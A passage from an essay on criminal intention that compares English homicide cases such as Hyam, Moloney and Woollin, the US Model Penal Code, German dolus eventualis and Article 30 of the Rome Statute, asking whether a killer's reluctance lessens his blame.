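English judges took nearly forty years to settle how to treat results the offender did not want. At the start of the 1960s, a driver called Smith tried to escape arrest with a policeman clinging to his car. The policeman fell in front of another car, which killed him. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, treated Smith as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen, so a merely foreseeable death could make someone a murderer. Parliament reversed this rule in 1967. Since then, as Lord Steyn explains in the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998), juries have had to consider what was actually in the accused's mind.

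In 1974 the House of Lords heard the appeal of Mrs Hyam, who had feared that her former lover was about to marry a Mrs Booth. According to the case summary *R v Hyam*, she drove to Mrs Booth's house at two in the morning, poured petrol through the letter box, lit it and went home without alerting anyone. Mrs Booth and her son escaped, but her two daughters died. Mrs Hyam said she had only meant to frighten Mrs Booth. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for murder if she knew the fire was highly likely to cause death or serious injury, and they convicted her. The Lords upheld the conviction by three to two, but the three in the majority disagreed about how likely the harm had to seem to her.

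Lord Diplock, who dissented on another point, saw no legal difference between wanting an evil result and knowing that one's act is likely to produce it. As Duff quotes him, both involve "willingness to produce the particular evil consequence", which is very close to Sidgwick's view. Lord Hailsham objected that it would be absurd to say a surgeon intends to kill her patient just because she knows the operation will very probably kill him. This is a good objection to Diplock's use of the word "intend". But the surgeon is blameless because she has an excellent reason to operate, and Mrs Hyam had no such reason for lighting the fire.

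Mrs Hyam's plea also looks weak if we ask what she did to avoid the deaths. The House of Lords' *R v Moloney* (1985) records that she made sure Mr Jones was not in the house before she lit the fire, so she could evidently protect somebody when she cared what happened to him. She also took trouble not to wake the people inside.

Moloney, a soldier, had been drinking with his stepfather when they competed to see who could load a shotgun faster. Moloney won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did, killing him. He said it had never occurred to him that he might hurt anybody. The trial judge told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees as probable, "whether he desires it or not", and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge held that foresight is only evidence of intention, and that a jury could rely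 on it only if the harm had seemed overwhelmingly probable.

To show that intention differs from desire, Lord Bridge gave the example of a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester, though he does not want to go there. Lord Bridge thought the man clearly intends to go to Manchester. Duff denies this, and also complains that the judgment is inconsistent. The example suggests that knowing a result is certain amounts to intending it, while other passages treat such knowledge as evidence from which a jury must infer something further. It is hard to say what that could be other than a desire.

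The guidance soon caused trouble in the case of two striking miners who pushed a concrete block off a bridge, killing a taxi driver who was taking another miner to work. They said they had meant to block the road and frighten the miner. The judge, following Lord Bridge, asked the jury whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of what the men did, and the jury convicted them of murder. The appeal courts found this misleading because it did not mention probability.

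Lord Lane then wrote a clearer jury direction in the case of Nedrick, who had set fire to a house with paraffin and killed a child. Under this direction, which vLex's *R v Woollin* quotes, a jury that needs more than a simple direction may infer intention only if it is sure that death or serious harm was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant knew this. Duff quotes Lord Lane's view that the inference that a defendant intended the result may be irresistible "however little he may have desired or wished it to happen".

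Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill him or seriously injure him. The trial judge first used Lord Lane's direction, but the next day he told the jury they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted him of murder, but the House of Lords substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn said the judge had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. He approved Lord Lane's test, whose effect was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result".

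Both sides agreed that Woollin had not wanted the harm, but this did not settle the case. His murder conviction was overturned because the jury might have convicted him for knowingly taking a risk well short of certainty. By the same rule, Ahmed, Brown and Clark are not guilty of murder at a 60% risk of death, though they are probably guilty of manslaughter. If all three had known that the drift was virtually certain to kill, a jury could convict them of murder, even though Ahmed hated the thought of it.

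The rule is narrow, but judges can still severely punish people who kill by taking risks. Lord Steyn considered a terrorist who plants a bomb and gives a warning, knowing that a disposal team will try to defuse it. If the bomb kills one of the team, the terrorist may not be guilty of murder, because he didn't think the death virtually certain. Lord Steyn accepted this because the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter and a judge could give him a life sentence.

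### What the jury may decide

Ahmed's feelings may still matter under this rule. According to the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), the Court of Appeal held in *Matthews* (2003) that a jury may find intention when the defendant knew death was virtually certain, but does not have to. The legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth object that nobody has said when a jury should decline to find intention. A jury could in theory convict Clark of murder but not Ahmed, because Ahmed seemed so unhappy about causing death.

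Judges might want to leave juries this freedom for cases like that of a father trapped with his baby at the top of a burning building. He throws the baby out, almost certain that the fall will kill it but certain that the fire will. Nobody would want to call him a murderer. But he has a justification, and it would be clearer to acquit him for that reason than to say he did not intend a death he foresaw as almost certain. In 2006 the Law Commission proposed keeping the jury's discretion, which it described as a drawback worth accepting to avoid more complicated rules. That may be a good practical reason, but it does not support the idea that reluctance should count.

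The Law Commission now proposes to divide murder in two. Killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder, the only kind to carry the compulsory life sentence. Killing with intent to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder. Someone who knowingly and unreasonably took a risk of death or serious injury, and so caused a death, would be guilty of reckless manslaughter. The Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the deadline for responses and 2028 as the expected date of the final report.

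If Mrs Hyam knew that the fire would very probably kill somebody but did not think it certain, these rules would classify her crime in different ways. The Lords called it murder in 1974. After Woollin it would presumably be manslaughter, unless the jury disbelieved her and decided that she was trying to hurt Mrs Booth. The Commission's 2006 plan would have made it second-degree murder, since that category included people who meant to cause fear and knew of a serious risk of death. Under the 2026 plan it would be reckless manslaughter. Her state of mind is the same throughout, so it is hard to believe that her moral blame changed each time the classification did.

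### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

American lawyers can avoid some of these difficulties because they do not have to stretch the word "intention". The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, gives separate names to different states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause it (quoted in Badar, 2009, *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*). He causes it knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow from what he does, and recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.

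At a 60% probability, Ahmed, Brown and Clark are all reckless. At virtual certainty they all act knowingly, and only Crane, who is trying to damage his neighbour's lungs, acts purposely towards that damage. Badar also quotes *United States v. Bailey* (1980), in which the US Supreme Court said that a person acts purposefully if he "consciously desires" the result. Taken literally, this might cover Clark, who likes the idea of his neighbour being ill. The Code's own wording is better, because the illness is not Clark's object and he would spray even if his neighbour stayed well.

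Under the Code, either purpose or knowledge is enough for murder. Recklessness is also enough if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. Jurors might reasonably find such indifference in both Brown and Ahmed, although this test may at first seem to make only Brown a murderer. They would have to judge each man's indifference from the circumstances of the killing, which were the same, since both took a 60% risk of killing someone to save £2,000.

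The difference matters more when someone helps with another person's crime. Under the Code, a helper is an accomplice only if they act in order to promote or facilitate the crime. The shopkeeper Ives only wanted his £50, so he would probably not be an accomplice, though he might well be guilty in England.

For some crimes, English judges have also required that the defendant actually aimed at the result. Duff mentions the case of Steane, who helped the enemy under duress. The Court of Appeal held that a jury need not conclude that he acted "with intent" to assist the enemy, although he knew that he would assist them. Duress explains this decision better than his not wanting the result does. If Steane had given the same help for a comfortable salary, few people would have wanted to acquit him, even if he had hated doing it.

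### Approving of a result in German law

German law has no category of recklessness. According to *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory*, this is why English and American courts can define oblique intention narrowly and German courts can't. If someone foresees a death without aiming at it, an English court can call him reckless, but a German court has to choose between intention and negligence.

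German lawyers use *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention in which the person thinks a result possible and, in some sense, accepts it. The idea has its roots in the nineteenth century, when Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach, who drafted the Bavarian Penal Code of 1813, thought the point of punishment was to suppress the will to break the law. His theory suited people who aim at a crime but not those who only foresee one, so later theorists widened their idea of the will to include them. The Reichsgericht, the highest German court until 1945, described a person acting with *dolus eventualis* as willing to bear the consequences of his act if they came about.

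Under the Reichsgericht's approval theory, a person had *dolus eventualis* only if he inwardly approved of the possible result. A sign of "inner disapproval" could therefore save him from conviction for an intentional crime. Of the rules in this section, this one is the most favorable to Ahmed's plea. Clark would be guilty of intentional killing and Ahmed only of negligent killing. It is less clear how the court should have treated Brown, who neither approves nor disapproves.

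After the war, the new Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had to decide whether a killer could escape in this way. Robbers had strangled a man with a leather belt to break his resistance, so that they could tie him up and rob him. They realised that he might die, and they thought this would be extremely unwelcome. He died. In 1955 the court held that they had killed him with *dolus eventualis*, because they accepted that he might die and still did not stop.

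German lawyers say that such robbers "approve" of the death in the legal sense, even if they dislike it. This use of "approve" is as strained as Sidgwick's use of "willed", but the decision seems right. The robbers would have preferred their victim to live, but not enough to give up the robbery. If disliking his death were a defence, almost anyone who killed for money could use it.

The court did not stick firmly to this position. In a later case, a man had unprotected sex knowing that he might infect the other person with HIV and that the infection might be fatal. The BGH convicted him of dangerous injury but not of intending to kill, because it assumed that people have a natural resistance to killing and that he had not overcome his. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* argues that this reasoning suits the old approval theory but can't be reconciled with the leather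 belt case. The criticism is fair. The court could have distinguished the cases without any theory about resistance to killing, by arguing that strangling someone is far more dangerous than a single act of unprotected sex.

### Trusting that the dogs would not bite

A later judgment from Hamburg sets out the formula that replaced simple approval (BGH 2001). Someone acts with *dolus eventualis* if he recognises that a result is possible and not entirely remote, and accepts it, even if he does not want it but has resigned himself to it. He is merely negligent if he does not agree to the result and trusts, seriously and not just vaguely, that it will not happen.

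The defendants were a young couple with two powerful dogs, Zeus and Gipsy. Both had attacked other dogs, and Gipsy had bitten a child on the arm. The authorities had ordered that Zeus be muzzled. After Gipsy chewed through a muzzle, the couple put off buying more because muzzles that fitted and looked good were too expensive. About six weeks after the attack on the child, the man let both dogs off their leads in a yard beside a primary school. The dogs jumped a 1.4-metre wall and killed a six-year-old boy in the playground. The man tried to pull them off and lay on top of the boy to shield him.

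The trial court convicted the couple of negligent killing and sentenced the man to three and a half years in prison and the woman to a suspended sentence of one year. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the couple had intended at least an injury. The BGH let the verdict stand, though it said the evidence could also have supported a different one. The couple had always checked that there were no children in the yard before unleashing the dogs. An injury would also have been very unwelcome to them, since they might have had to pay a fine or give up the dogs. The judges also saw the attempts to save the boy, and the couple's distress at his death, as evidence that the couple were not indifferent to children's safety.

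Some of this evidence is better than the rest. Checking the yard for children was a real precaution, though a poor one. But the man's courage in the playground is better evidence of how he felt once the dogs were biting a child than of what he was prepared to risk when he let them go. The fear of fines doesn't show concern for anybody's safety. And the couple had refused to protect other people when all it would have taken was two ugly muzzles, which looks much worse than Ahmed's refusal to lose £2,000.

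Self-deception also helped them, which is troubling. The trial court found that they had learned to deal with problems by denying them and had largely pushed the danger out of their minds. An owner who admitted to himself that the dogs might bite a child, and let them loose anyway, would have been more likely to be convicted of an intentional crime.

Taylor (2004), in *Concepts of intention in German criminal law*, separates two elements in *dolus eventualis*: what the accused knew about the risk, which common-law courts also consider, and an element of will or disposition, which the common law lacks. Taylor concludes that the second element is implausible and that European countries should leave it out if they ever harmonise their criminal laws.

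Taylor's conclusion seems right about the leather belt case, where the element of will made no difference to the verdict. The robbers hated the idea of the death, but the court convicted them because they knew the risk and carried on. Trust is a harder case. If it lowers the risk that a man believes he is taking, as the forecast did for Ahmed, we can treat it as part of what he knew, and otherwise it is only hope. The formula seems to need an element of will only for people with muddled beliefs, such as the dog owners, and it is doubtful that a court can tell what such people had inwardly accepted.

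A German lawyer could reply that German law has no middle category of recklessness, so judges who relied on knowledge alone would have to convict many dangerous drivers of intentional crimes. A driver who overtakes just before the top of a hill may know that a car could be coming, but courts usually call this negligence. A middle category would solve this problem more directly, however. French law has one for people who deliberately put others in danger, and French writers use the same driver as an example.

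### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

The lawyers who set up the International Criminal Court had to combine these traditions. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires "intent and knowledge". As Badar explains, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under this definition, a soldier who destroys a building knowing civilians are inside intends their deaths, even if he wishes the civilians were elsewhere.

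Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers certain and nearly certain harm, but judges disagreed about whether it also covers *dolus eventualis*. In January 2007 a pre-trial chamber held that it does when confirming charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. In September 2008 the same chamber confirmed charges against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui over an attack on the village of Bogoro. It relied on the defendants' aims and their knowledge of what would necessarily follow, and did not discuss whether *dolus eventualis* was enough. The chamber thus retreated from its earlier position without directly contradicting it. Katanga's lawyers sought leave to appeal partly because they feared that the concept might be reintroduced indirectly.

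Badar argues that *dolus eventualis* belongs in Article 30 because many legal systems accept it as a basis for intentional crimes. Later judges at the court rejected it, both in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2009 and in the conviction of Lubanga in 2012. The wording of the article supports them, since it refers to a consequence that "will occur", while *dolus eventualis* also covers one that may well occur.

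The narrow reading can still seem too lenient. Suppose a commander shells a village, thinking there is a 60% chance that families are still hiding there. On that reading he does not intend their deaths, whether he dreads them or has no feelings about them. Badar's reading would allow a conviction if he had accepted the deaths, but the judges would then have to decide, probably years later, whether he had seriously trusted that the village was empty. It would be simpler for the law to state explicitly that recklessness is enough for some war crimes.

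### Is it worse to intend a harm than to know it will happen?

Lawyers who separate purpose from knowledge often assume that purpose is worse. Duff agrees that intending a harm can make someone more culpable than knowingly causing it. But he argues that the narrow and broad senses of "intention" belong to rival moral views about what it is to be a responsible agent, so the word's ordinary meaning can't settle the matter. On one view, people are responsible mainly for the outcomes they control, so an expected death counts as much as an intended one. On the other, it also matters what their actions are directed at, so someone who sets out to kill is more closely connected to the death than someone who merely expects it.

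One can accept such a connection and still doubt that it adds to the blame. The man in the earlier example blows up a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo. Suppose another man does so because he has insured the life of one of the hundred passengers. He intends that passenger's death as a means, and he knows that the other ninety-nine deaths are certain side effects. It would be very odd to say that he is more to blame for killing the insured passenger than for killing the woman in the next seat, since he would gladly have collected the money without hurting either of them.

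Duff could answer that the insured passenger suffered a different wrong, because the bomber singled him out and attacked him. His family might well feel this as a special insult. But the woman's family could reply that the bomber did not think her life worth even that much attention. Neither complaint seems clearly stronger. The contrast is much sharper with a man who blows up the plane because he enjoys the thought of people dying. If he is worse than both insurance bombers, as most people would probably say, the important difference may be whether someone wants the harm for its own sake.

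The law could still punish intended harm more severely because people who intend harm may try again, but that risk does not make them more to blame for what they have already done.

### Why legal rules are imperfect evidence about blame

Many courts have refused to treat disapproval as a defence, which is some evidence that it doesn't matter morally. Judges have heard the plea from real people with real victims, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that robbers could not escape liability because they had not wanted their victim to die. But judges also have reasons for ignoring disapproval that have nothing to do with blame, so their refusal doesn't settle the moral question.

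One of these reasons is that reluctance is hard to prove. The judge at Mrs Hyam's trial told the jury that they could not attach a meter to her to measure her intentions, and feelings of regret are at least as hard to measure. If defendants could avoid a murder conviction by claiming to have been reluctant, most would claim it. A rule that ignores reluctance might therefore be sensible even if Ahmed is a little less to blame than Brown. Duff points out that a concept that works well in ordinary life may be unsuitable for a criminal trial, where jurors have to agree and be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

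Judges may also decide who is guilty first and define intention afterwards. Duff suspects that Lord Bridge started from the belief that a terrorist bomber is a murderer and then looked for an account of intention that would make him one. Duff thinks such judgments may still have value, since they may reflect a good understanding of the cases that the judge has not yet put into words. But a definition chosen to fit a judgment isn't independent evidence that the judgment was right.

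Finally, a verdict is a coarse measure of blame. English law has only two general homicide offences, murder and manslaughter, and because murder carries a compulsory life sentence, it is important to keep less culpable killers out of that category. The Law Commission explains that for every other crime, judges can allow for reduced culpability when they pass sentence. The German judges did something similar when they accepted mild sentences for the dog owners, partly because of the efforts to save the boy and partly because the authorities shared the fault. So if Ahmed and Brown were both convicted of manslaughter, a judge could still give Ahmed a shorter prison sentence. The judge would have a much better reason to do so if Ahmed had telephoned his neighbour before spraying than if he had only wept at his trial.
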